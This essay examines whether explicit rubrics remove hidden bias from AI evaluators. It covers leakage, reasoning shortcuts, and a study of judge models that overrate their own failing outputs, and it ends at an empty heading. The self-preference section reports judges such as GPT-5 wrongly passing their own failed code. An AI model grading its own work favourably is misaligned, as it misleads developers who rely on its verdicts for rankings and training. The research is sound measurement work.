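# Whether explicit rules remove hidden bias from AI evaluators or only move it

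## Rule layers and the places where bias can sit

An AI evaluator is any system that scores or ranks the outputs of an AI model. Developers need evaluators to report results, such as which of two chatbots gives better medical advice, and to train models to produce outputs that the evaluator scores highly. A short program can check some outputs, such as the answer to a sum or software that has to pass tests. Most of what people ask of a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) can't be checked this way. For example, no simple program can tell whether a letter of condolence has the right tone, and having people read millions of such letters would cost too much.

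For these cases, developers have mostly turned to other models. A judge model is a language model prompted to act as an evaluator. It receives the question, the answer and some instructions, and returns a score or a preference. A reward model is trained on preference data, which are pairs of answers with a record of which one a person or another model preferred. It learns to turn those preferences into a single number, and developers then train a second model to raise that number. Either kind of evaluator can give a holistic score, meaning one overall impression of the answer. Preference data record which answer was preferred but not why, and reward models tend to pick up superficial features. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among them.

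Many evaluators now work from a written standard. A criterion is one written requirement that an answer meets or fails, or on which it earns a grade. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with weights that set how much each one counts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey, traces the idea to educational measurement and sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the standard. Analytic rubrics grade a few separate dimensions, such as clarity, while atomic rubrics break the standard into yes/no statements. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) describes medical rubrics that add points for clinically correct advice and subtract them for unsafe instructions or missed warning signs. Such a list shows readers what the evaluator should reward, but there is dispute over whether it also prevents the evaluator from rewarding things it should not.

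### The form of the score

The explicit part of an evaluator, its written criteria and the formula that combines them, is its rule layer. The score that such an evaluator gives to an answer x has this general form:

S(x) = Σ wᵢ gᵢ(x) + R(x)

Here gᵢ(x) is the criterion verdict, which is whether answer x meets criterion i. It is 1 for "met", 0 for "not met", or a value in between if the criterion allows partial credit. The weight wᵢ is how much criterion i counts. R(x) is the learned remainder, meaning any part of the total that comes from a learned model and not from the criteria.

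A verdict can come from a program, a person or a judge model. A program's verdict, called a code check, suits criteria that leave nothing to interpretation. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a benchmark from instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes an evaluator that uses both a program and a judge model. When the evaluator can extract the relevant content, such as an option letter or a time of day, a program compares it with a known target. Criteria that still require an understanding of language, termed "fuzzy" in the paper, go to the judge model. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric-based evaluation, put each criterion to the judge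 model in a separate call and ask for "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess".

Several familiar designs are special cases of the formula. When R(x) = 0, the rule layer is the whole evaluator. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. They divide the weighted sum of the verdicts by the sum of the weights, which makes rubrics of different lengths comparable. The smallest instance is a mathematics problem with a known answer, which has one criterion with a weight of 1, checked by code. When there are no criteria, S(x) = R(x), and the evaluator is a holistic judge or an ordinary reward model. Mixed designs keep both parts. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, for example, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) add a weighted sum of rule features to an existing reward model's score.

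In what Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, the judge model receives the whole rubric, including its importance labels, and returns a single number. This arrangement is easy to misclassify because readers see the same criteria as before. But the rule layer is incomplete because no formula connects those criteria to the score, so the entire score belongs to R(x).

### Hidden bias and its four entrances

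An evaluator has a hidden bias when something its stated standard treats as irrelevant systematically affects its scores and its own report does not show the effect. This excludes noise, so a judge model that scores the same answer differently on different days is unreliable, but it is biased only if its errors lean one way. What counts as irrelevant depends on the stated standard. For example, a preference for short answers is a bias in a test of accuracy but appropriate in a test of concision. The report is whatever the evaluator provides with the score, which for a rule layer usually means the verdicts and the weights.

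Measurement specialists call such an effect construct-irrelevant variance, and *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on ratings by language models, warns that high agreement among raters does not rule it out; raters who share a bias will agree with one another. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the measured quality unchanged, and change it when a small edit alters that quality. Without the second requirement, an evaluator that gave every answer the same mark would pass as perfectly unbiased.

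Bias can enter first through the choice and wording of the rules. Suppose a rubric for finding the most persuasive letter of complaint asks for "a detailed account of every step". Even an evaluator that applies this criterion perfectly will favour the longer letter, because the criterion itself rewards length. Omissions matter too. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turn the constitution that the AI company Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into a rubric. They point out that any behaviour missing from a rubric stays outside direct control, and that training pressure may shift to it.

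Bias can also enter through the verdicts on individual criteria. Whatever sways a judge model's overall impression of an answer can also sway its decision about whether the answer is "complete". In a halo effect, one general impression pulls the scores on separate criteria towards each other; Rao and Callison-Burch use separate calls partly to limit this. Judge models may also show self-preference, a tendency to overrate their own outputs compared with those of unrelated models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examines this tendency under yes/no criteria. Length can affect verdicts simply because a longer reply has more opportunities to satisfy a criterion, as noted in *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to people in crisis.

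Bias can enter through the weights, even though they are plain numbers and look like the most open part of the system. Gunjal and colleagues set theirs by hand, at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. Gaebler and colleagues instead fit the initial weights so that the weighted sum predicts how a language model ranked the same answers, which can carry the model's leanings into the weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines how a criterion's real influence can differ from its stated weight. If a judge model gives grades between 0.4 and 0.6 on one criterion and between 0 and 1 on another, and the two have equal weights, the second can move the total five times as far.

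The learned remainder, R(x), can carry any bias that a holistic evaluator can. The report may show how large R(x) is, but not why it is that large.

### How a bias divides among the parts

Take two answers x and x′ that are equally good by the stated standard and differ only in some irrelevant feature, such as length. Write Δ for the change from x to x′. If the weights are fixed, subtracting one score from the other gives

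ΔS = Σ wᵢ Δgᵢ + ΔR

The irrelevant feature changes the total by the sum of each criterion's weight times the change in its verdict, Δgᵢ, plus the change in the remainder. Judge models do not always return the same verdict twice, so Δgᵢ is best read as a change in the probability of a "met" verdict and averaged over many pairs of answers.

The first term combines the effects of the rules and the verdicts. To separate them, let gᵢ* be the verdict that a perfectly accurate reader of criterion i would give, and let eᵢ be the judge's error, so that gᵢ = gᵢ* + eᵢ. Then Δgᵢ = Δgᵢ* + Δeᵢ. Δgᵢ* comes from the wording of the rule, so it would remain even with a perfect judge. Δeᵢ comes from the judge's errors, which a better judge could remove. If a criterion is vague, nobody can say what gᵢ* is, which is itself a defect of the rule. Fixed weights create no effect of their own, but they determine how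 much of a distorted verdict reaches the total.

The effective weights can vary between answers, although they are fixed in the formula. *Autorubric* includes an option to leave out any criterion the judge model cannot assess, so that the remaining criteria share the total weight. If longer answers make the judge abstain less often, length also changes the effective weights, and the equation needs an extra term, Σ gᵢ(x′) Δwᵢ.

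In terms of the equation, a bias may be removed, reduced, made visible or relocated when a rule layer replaces a holistic judge. It is removed if every term is zero. A total of zero is weaker evidence of removal, because positive and negative terms may cancel, and that balance may not survive the next revision of the rubric. The bias is reduced if ΔS shrinks. It becomes visible if the effect persists but the report shows it under a name that a reader would recognise, such as a criterion for flattery with a positive weight. It is relocated if it leaves the overall judgement but returns through the rules, the verdicts, the weights or the remainder. These outcomes can occur together, and a rule layer may well shrink a bias and relocate the rest.

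### An invented example

In this invented example, a holistic judge marks answers out of 10 and gives the longer of two equally good answers 1.0 extra point. Its developers replace it with a rule layer that weights correctness at 5, completeness at 3 and clarity at 2, and they keep a small learned remainder. A judge model decides whether an answer has met each criterion. Greater length does not affect the chance of a "met" verdict on correctness, but it raises the chance by 0.2 on completeness, lowers it by 0.05 on clarity, and adds 0.4 to the remainder.

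| Part of the score | Weight | Change in chance of "met" | Extra points for the longer answer | Extra points with a code check for completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Completeness | 3 | +0.2 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Clarity | 2 | −0.05 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Learned remainder | – | – | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Total | | | +0.9 | +0.3 |

The rule layer has cut the bias by a tenth, from 1.0 to 0.9, but 0.6 points of the remaining bias now appear on the score sheet as "completeness". That entry is false, because the two answers are assumed to be equally complete, and a reader who trusts it will conclude that the longer answer is more complete. In this respect the developers are worse off than before, since nobody mistook the holistic judge's extra point for a finding about completeness. However, a developer who suspects the completeness verdict can now test it separately.

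Suppose the developers replace the verdict with a code check that looks for a fixed set of required points and ignores length. The total bias falls to 0.3, so most of the original bias is gone, and what is left is mainly in the remainder. But correcting one verdict can increase the total bias. If the developers next change the clarity verdict so that it ignores length too, the total rises to 0.4, because the small penalty on clarity had been offsetting part of the remainder.

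The example stipulates equal quality, but in practice length and quality often go together. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) notes that an answer which covers more of the criteria is both longer and better, so length can stand in for completeness. In *DistressBench*, for instance, clinicians want to see a crisis line or a safety plan, and including one makes an answer longer. A correlation between length and "met" verdicts is therefore not enough to establish a bias. The code check can also introduce a bias of its own. A program that searches for fixed phrases will miss an answer that makes the same point in other words, which replaces a bias towards length with a bias towards certain vocabulary.

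### The claim for rules, and the doubt about it

The best argument for a rule layer is that people can inspect, test and correct the rules, even if the rules are biased. Anyone can read the criteria before the evaluator scores an answer. A physician who thinks a rubric undervalues plain language can contest a specific line and its weight. Rao and Callison-Burch note that giving a separate verdict on each criterion lets developers measure agreement for each one and find those that are unreliable. Developers can then reword a criterion, change its weight or replace it with a code check, without new preference data.

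Gaebler and colleagues add that an explicit reward separates what judges happen to prefer from what developers intend to reward. They see two defences against biased preferences. One is exposure, since anyone can see a positive weight on an unwanted behaviour. The other is restriction, because a rule layer can pass on only those differences that affect some criterion's verdict. The decomposition makes this second defence exact. If R(x) is zero and no verdict depends on a feature, then ΔS is zero for any fixed weights, even those fitted to thoroughly prejudiced data. This guarantee is strong, but its condition is hard to meet. As Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge, a bias can still get through where other criteria correlate with the feature.

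Critics raise three objections to explicit rules. First, the rules reflect the priorities of the people who write them, so a writer's bias can become the standard. Second, an opaque model usually decides whether an answer meets each rule, so the old judgement remains, split into smaller decisions. Third, developers reintroduce learned judgement whenever they fit the rules' weights to somebody's preferences.

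If the critics are right, a rubric can produce an interpretability illusion, meaning an explanation that looks complete and readable but does not describe what produced the score. The phrase also has a narrower technical sense in research on the internal workings of neural networks, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues dispute in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws the underlying distinction between plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. A judge model that writes a sensible reason beside each verdict may, in the terms of *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), be generating a rationale without identifying the source of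 the decision. Rao and Callison-Burch, whose software requires such a reason for every verdict, call these reasons post-hoc rationalisations and say they do not replace human review.

Part of a rule layer's explanation is faithful by construction. If there is no remainder, the total is the weighted sum of the verdicts, and anyone can check the addition. But the labels may mislead a reader who takes the word "completeness" as an account of why the judge model returned a 1. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a test. If an explanation is faithful, an observer who has read it should be better at predicting what the model does with similar cases than one who has not. In the invented example, an observer who knew only the three criteria and their weights would predict that a longer answer of equal quality earns the same score, but under the first version of the rule layer it earns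 0.9 points more.

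## Formal results on whether named criteria mean what they say

The observer in the invented example predicts wrongly because the word "completeness" does not describe what the verdict depends on. Researchers in a related field have analysed this problem mathematically, mostly in image classifiers that must identify named concepts and then use them to predict a label. Some of this work studies leakage, where a concept's score carries information beyond the concept. Other work studies reasoning shortcuts, where a system follows its rule and labels every case correctly, but its concepts represent something other than what they are named for.

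### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network with two stages. The first maps an input, such as a photograph of a bird, to scores for named concepts, such as "black wings". The second maps those scores to a label, such as the species. A person can read the concept scores and intervene by replacing a wrong score with the right one and rerunning the second stage. The concept scores correspond to criterion verdicts in a rule layer, and the second stage corresponds to the weighted sum.

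Developers often train both stages together, with one penalty for wrong labels and another, weighted by a parameter λ, for wrong concepts. The concept penalty forces the score to encode the concept but doesn't keep other information out. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that, in the worst case, a score could encode the entire photograph and still predict "black wings" perfectly.

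Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage through mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true concept, Ĉᵢ the model's score for it, and Y the label. The score leaks information about the task when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

This means the score gives more information about the label than the concept itself could. Similarly, leakage between concepts means that the learned scores predict one another better than the true concepts do.

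Their simplest example has two yes/no concepts, c1 and c2, and the label is "c1 OR c2". Suppose the concepts are independent and each is true half the time. The label is then 1 in three cases out of four, so its uncertainty is 0.81 bits. Knowing c1 removes 0.31 bits, because the label is certain when c1 is true and a coin toss when it is false. Suppose the first stage gives c1 a score of 0.9 when c1 is true, 0.4 when only c2 is true, and 0.1 when neither is. With a threshold of 0.5, the score classifies c1 correctly every time. But it also determines the label, so it carries all 0.81 bits. A reader would take 0.4 for mild doubt about c1, when it actually indicates that c2 is true. A hard yes/no output would turn both 0.4 and 0.1 into "no", which would remove the extra half a bit.

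Parisini and colleagues trained three models on this OR task. In the hard model, the two stages learned separately and only yes/no values passed between them. A soft model with λ = 1 had nearly the same concept accuracy as the hard model, but its scores for concept 1 also varied with concept 2 and the label. In a soft model with λ = 0.01, the scores for concept 1 resembled the label more than the concept. When the researchers replaced predicted concepts with true ones, one at a time, the hard model's accuracy rose steadily, while the models with more leakage did worse.

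In a second comparison, on images of coloured shapes, two soft models both reached 100% accuracy on concepts and on labels. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, one model lost no accuracy, but the other scored 67 percentage points lower than a second stage trained on the true concepts. Its second stage had learned to use information in the scores that the true concepts did not contain, and the accuracy figures had not shown this.

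Two of the causes of leakage that the researchers identify have counterparts in rubrics. Leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed concepts that the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when the second stage was a linear formula and the task was not linear. A rule layer that computes a weighted sum is also linear. For example, it cannot give credit for citing a source only if the answer also describes the source correctly, unless someone writes that combination as its own criterion. When the system is trained jointly, such gaps tend to make the concept scores encode what the formula cannot express.

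Many rubric evaluators already use hard yes/no verdicts, so they might seem safe. A hard verdict does remove any message hidden in the decimals, but it can still be wrong in a systematic way. Suppose a judge model passes incomplete answers as "complete" more often when they are long. Such a verdict may well tell less about an answer's quality than true completeness would, in which case the inequality above registers no leakage. Almudévar and colleagues use a stricter condition that does catch the error. In the same notation, with X for the whole input, it is

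I(Ĉᵢ; X | Cᵢ) = 0

This means that once the true concept is known, nothing else about the input helps to predict the score. For a judge model, two answers with the same true verdict would have the same chance of "met", whatever their length or style. The judge's errors would then add nothing to the difference between the two answers' totals. The condition is in effect a formal definition of an unbiased verdict. Almudévar and colleagues try to meet it by adding a penalty during training, which a developer who only prompts a finished judge model cannot do.

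### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, objects that lists of concepts are hardly ever complete. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from features of a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts records. Whenever the input holds information about the label that the concepts lack, I(Y; X | C) > 0, a model confined to the concepts is less accurate than a leaky model could be.

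The loss in accuracy can be large. Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird classifiers on photographs labelled with only 22 of the usual 112 attributes. A model with separately trained stages identified species with 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid with 500 extra unnamed channels reached 73.3%, and its concept scores were almost as accurate as the first model's. Correcting the hybrid's concepts also improved its labels, provided that training had penalised label errors made after the true concepts were substituted. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the leaked information supplies what the concepts lack about the label and if the information about each concept stays in a known place where a person can override it.

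This is good evidence that leakage need not ruin accuracy or human control, but weaker evidence about hidden bias. The first condition requires the unnamed part to preserve everything in the input that helps predict the label. If the labels are human preferences and people favour long answers, length helps predict the labels, so even perfectly "benign" leakage would pass the bias on. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that learning from spurious correlations is a legitimate worry, but treats it as a general problem of neural networks and leaves it aside.

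The paper also argues that the hybrid uses concepts much as the stricter model does. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.31 of their five largest weights, close to the 4.45 shared by two strict models trained from different random starts. But this comparison covers only the largest weights, and five hundred small ones can have a large combined effect. Because the concept scores were of similar quality, most of the gain of almost 26 points presumably came through the unnamed channels.

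Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that a task does not suit a concept-based model if nobody can supply the missing concepts. The disagreement is partly about what the model is for. Someone who wants the correct species will accept unnamed channels, but they may not be acceptable to someone who has to justify each decision. In an evaluator, those channels would be a learned remainder. A developer who knows that a rubric is incomplete can add such a remainder openly and report its size. That seems better than letting the missing considerations influence verdicts that are supposed to be about something else.

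### Reasoning shortcuts and the driving example

In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a neural network extracts concepts and a human-written logical rule turns them into a label. The training data usually give only the correct label, because labelling every concept is expensive. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but differs from the true concepts.

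Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, which is the OR rule again. Suppose the network has swapped the two concepts, so that it reports a red light when it sees a pedestrian and vice versa. The table shows what happens in every case, first for the car and then for an ambulance with the same network. The ambulance may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

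| On the road | Concepts the network reports | Car's action | Ambulance's action | Correct action for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The car acts correctly in all four rows, but the ambulance drives at the pedestrian. Even the car's explanation is false, because it cites a red light when the car stops for a person.

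More data of the same kind cannot help, because the table already contains every combination. Further scenes would only repeat these four rows, in which the correct network and the swapped network choose the same action. Training compares only actions, so it cannot distinguish the two networks. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of this research, states the general result that if the rule gives the same label to more than one combination of concepts, and the network is flexible enough, even infinite data cannot single out the correct concepts. The overview also includes a theorem that under similar conditions the error on concepts can grow without limit while the error on labels is zero.

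Adding a different kind of data can help if the original set had gaps. For example, a system might learn to read handwritten digits only from their sums, with 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 as its training data. It could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the reading of 5, and therefore of 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then fixes 3, and therefore 2. The new examples work because they contain combinations on which the right and wrong readings disagree, whereas the driving rule has no such combinations.

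Trained systems do learn these shortcuts. In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained three types of predictor on every combination of three bits to report whether the number of ones was odd. They kept 30 nearly perfect models of each type, and all of them had learned a shortcut. When the task was adding two digits, again with every pair present, between 83% and 100% of the models had learned one.

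They also tested predictors on real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four actions. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and here runs from 0 to 100. A predictor trained only on actions scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Training on concept labels as well raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. A developer who compared only the action scores would pick the predictor with the worse concepts.

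### Symmetries and the conditions that rule shortcuts out

Shortcuts arise from symmetries in the rule, meaning changes to the concepts that leave the label as it was. Let g be a true combination of concepts, β the rule that turns a combination into a label, and α a relabelling that replaces each true combination with a reported one. If each true combination always leads to the same report, the number of possible shortcuts is

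#{α : β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data} − 1

The symbol # stands for "the number of", and the subtraction removes the one relabelling that changes nothing. When M combinations share a label, there are M^M ways to relabel them among themselves. In the driving example, three combinations mean "stop" and one means "go". If the network is free to learn any relabelling, there are 3³ × 1¹ = 27 relabellings, of which 26 are shortcuts, including the swap in the table. A rule that outputs 2c1 + c2 gives each of the four combinations its own label (0, 1, 2 or 3), so there are no shortcuts.

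The theory also specifies when correct labels are enough. If the count is zero, and hedging between concept readings that imply different labels never makes the rule more certain of a label, then a network that fits the labels perfectly must have the right concepts. Developers can bring the count down in several ways:

- They can label the concepts directly. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues proved that labels for every concept in every combination leave only the correct reading. The cost grows quickly, since 20 yes/no concepts have more than a million combinations. With only some of them labelled, a flexible network can fit those and misread the rest.
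- They can train the same concepts on a second task. Learning sums and products together fixes the digits in the example above, and the ambulance's rule would expose the swap of pedestrians and red lights. The second task has to be well chosen, because asking which digit is larger leaves some shortcuts in place.
- They can restrict the network. When the researchers made it process each bit or digit separately, the share of shortcuts in the two experiments with complete data fell to zero. This is harder with a street scene, where the system first has to find out which part of the image belongs to which object.

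Direct labels are the most general remedy, but they have to be good. In the driving experiment, they failed to repair the concepts behind "turn left" because the annotations were poor. Marconato and colleagues warn in their 2026 overview that using large pretrained models as annotators can add considerable noise to training. The same caution applies to checking one judge model's verdicts against another's.

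### What carries over to judge models

These theorems describe networks that learn their concepts from the final labels, so they do not apply directly to a typical rubric evaluator. Most judge models learned the meaning of words such as "polite" from text, before anyone wrote the rubric. The weighted sum does not reward a prompted judge for confusing politeness with accuracy. The mathematical existence of a shortcut is therefore not evidence that a judge model uses it.

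Some evaluator designs are closer to the models the theory describes. Developers may fine-tune a judge model so that its totals match people's overall ratings, which recreates the training that produces shortcuts. They may also fit the criteria's weights to preferences, using the judge's probabilities that each criterion is met as inputs. An evaluator with fitted weights has much the same structure as a concept model in which a language model proposes the concepts, a second pretrained model scores images on them, and only the final stage learns from labels. Parisini and colleagues argue that this kind of concept model is open to leakage in the same way as others whose second stage learns from predicted concepts, but nobody has proved that the evaluator leaks to the same degree.

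The arithmetic does carry over in full. A correct total does not prove that the verdicts behind it are correct. Under Gunjal and colleagues' weights, for example, meeting one essential criterion (1.0) earns as much as meeting an important and an optional one (0.7 + 0.3). The invented rubric has the same defect, since 5 = 3 + 2. In a rubric of ten criteria worth one point each, 252 patterns of verdicts give a total of 5. A developer could therefore find that a judge's totals match experts' totals perfectly even though the judge regularly confuses two criteria.

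Weights of 4, 2 and 1 would give each pattern of yes/no verdicts its own total, so two sets of verdicts with the same total would have to be identical. This is of limited use in practice because weights are supposed to express importance, partial credit makes the totals ambiguous again, and comparing rankings or preferences gives even less information than comparing totals.

A problem like the one in the ambulance example arises when developers change a weight. Suppose a judge's "safety" verdict mostly tracks a cautious tone, and cautious-sounding answers in the test data also tend to be safe. The total scores then look fine. But a developer who raises the weight on safety for a medical product will mainly be rewarding tone. Changing weights safely therefore depends on each verdict measuring the criterion it is named for, and good totals under the old weights do not establish this.

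Putting each criterion to the judge in a separate call only partly resembles the restricted networks above. Those networks received one digit at a time, whereas each call to a judge model normally includes the whole answer. Comparing several judges on each criterion is a more useful idea to take from the shortcut literature. There, if networks agree on labels but disagree on a concept, the labels did not determine that concept. Similarly, disagreement between judges on a criterion is a warning about that criterion. Agreement proves little, because the judges may share an error.

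### When a rule layer guarantees what it reports

A full guarantee is possible when code checks produce all the verdicts, the weights are fixed before the evaluator sees an answer, and no learned term is added to the score. Anyone with the answer, the programs and the weights can then recompute the score exactly. If two answers receive different totals, particular checks account for the whole difference, and there is no learned component that could contain a hidden bias.

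The guarantee covers what the programs do, and covers their names only as far as those names describe the programs. A check called "more than 400 words" does what its name describes, but a check called "well supported" that counts links will pass an answer with three broken ones. Training creates the same mismatch between name and meaning in a neural network, but here a person created it and a reader can find it in the code.

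For verdicts from a judge model, the nearest substitute is to have people label a sample of the verdicts, which gives a bound instead of a guarantee. Suppose the judge errs at most 5% of the time on each criterion, for long and short answers alike and whether or not the answer truly meets the criterion. With fixed weights of 5, 3 and 2 and no remainder, its errors can favour the longer of two answers with the same true verdicts by at most 0.05 × (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.5 points out of 10 on average. An overall error rate of 5% would not ensure this, because if one answer in ten is long, the judge could be wrong about half of the long answers and never about the others. The bound also assumes that the criterion is clear enough to have a right verdict, and that future answers resemble the sample.

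These three conditions don't restrict which rules an evaluator can use. An evaluator whose only rule is a code check that a text has more than 400 words satisfies all of them, and its stated criterion is exactly what it measures, but it would be useless for judging letters of condolence.

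## Experiments where the right verdict is known

A judge model's errors are easiest to measure on criteria that a program can also check. The program supplies the true verdict, gᵢ*, so any disagreement is the judge's error, eᵢ, and can't be attributed to a vague rule. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Pombal, Rei and Martins used this method to test whether judge models overrate their own outputs even when every criterion is objective.

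They used two benchmarks. IFEval, the set of checkable instructions by Zhou and colleagues, has 541 prompts. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems with tests that check the solutions, and the researchers used 177 of these problems, with 5,685 different tests. They turned each instruction and each test into a yes/no criterion. Twelve models released in 2025, from five families, answered the prompts. Each model then judged all twelve sets of answers without seeing the true verdicts.

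### A ratio for self-preference

A judge that passes many of its own failures may simply be lenient with everyone. Pombal and colleagues therefore compare two rates:

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge wrongly passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes)

A failure is one criterion that an answer does not meet. Models from the judge's own family do not count as unrelated. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. In the table, an asterisk marks a ratio significantly above 1. All columns except the last refer to LiveCodeBench.

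| Judge | Correct verdicts | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Ratio on IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15* | 1.47 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97* | 1.30 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21* | 1.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78* | 0.98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71* | 1.15 |
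| Gemma 3 4B | 46% | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.54* | 1.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34* | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17* | 1.05 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 79% | 30.4% | 28.1% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.08* |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.30* |

GPT-5's ratio of 20.15 is far above the LiveCodeBench median of about 1.4, yet GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge. This is possible because the ratio depends only on failures, and GPT-5 failed only 337 tests. As a judge, it wrongly passed 128 of those failures, which is less than 0.2% of its roughly 70,000 verdicts and hardly affects its accuracy. But if nothing offset these errors, they would add about 2 points to GPT-5's own measured pass rate of 94%, which could decide a close ranking.

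The ratio also has a ceiling that depends on how lenient the judge is. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed 58% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.73 even if it had passed every failure of its own. The gap between its two rates is 20 percentage points, against 36 for GPT-5, a much smaller contrast than between their ratios of 1.34 and 20.15. A useless judge can also have a ratio close to 1. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B showed almost no self-preference because it caught almost no failures. It wrongly passed 98.6% of its own and 95.8% of unrelated models'.

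Eleven of the twelve IFEval ratios are above 1, but only two are significantly above 1. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on 7 wrong passes among 32 failures, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. The common direction is suggestive, but the twelve results are not independent because the judges all graded the same answers.

### Whether difficulty explains the ratio

A strong model's failures may be subtler than a weak model's, in which case GPT-5 would pass more of its own failures because any judge would find them harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the LiveCodeBench answers by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. If difficulty explained the whole effect, the ratio should fall to about 1 within each group.

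For GPT-5 it was 13.7 where the judges were right 50–60% of the time, 14.7 at 60–70%, 7.4 at 70–80%, and zero at 80–90%. According to a note in the paper, zeros are due to empty groups. However, in the paper's breakdown, 21.4% of GPT-5's failures were among answers that the judges graded with at least 80% accuracy. The zero therefore more likely means that GPT-5 caught all its own failures in that group and favours itself only where faults are hard to see.

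This control is fairly rough because the groups are wide and the measure of difficulty includes the verdicts of the judge under test. The result is also less clear for GPT-oss-120B, whose ratio was 1.1 in the 50–60% group and 2.0 in the 60–70% group, with intervals that include 1.

A closer comparison uses only tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model failed. On these, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own program 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12.3 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's. Each ratio is based on fewer than 250 tests, and one program's failure on a test can be more obvious than the other's. Still, the uncertainty intervals for both ratios lie entirely above 3. GPT-5 does appear to favor its own code, but a factor of 20 overstates how much.

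The smaller ratios are easier to doubt. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, studied judges that choose between two answers. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse one, replaced it with another model's similarly poor answer, and kept the opposing answer the same. They counted as self-preference only the extra votes the judge's own answer received compared with the substitute. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained. Most of the apparent bias came from judges' uncertainty on questions they could not answer well.

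That percentage does not apply directly to rubrics, because Roytburg and colleagues used pairwise votes and mostly models from 2024, and Pombal and colleagues' ratio already includes a comparison with other models' failures. Some larger models also kept a sizeable bias under the stricter test. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. But a ratio of 1.1 or 1.3 could well reflect a difference in difficulty.

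Pombal and colleagues also asked the nine open-weight judges, whose weights anyone can download, whether they had written each program. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge correctly recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. This suggests that recognition causes the bias, although it is only a correlation. The ratio also rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of each judge's own programs to 5.32 for the longest, which difficulty could explain just as well as recognition. More reasoning before the verdict did not reduce the bias. On IFEval, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 84% to 92%, but also raised its ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6.

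### Rubrics, direct scores and pairwise comparison

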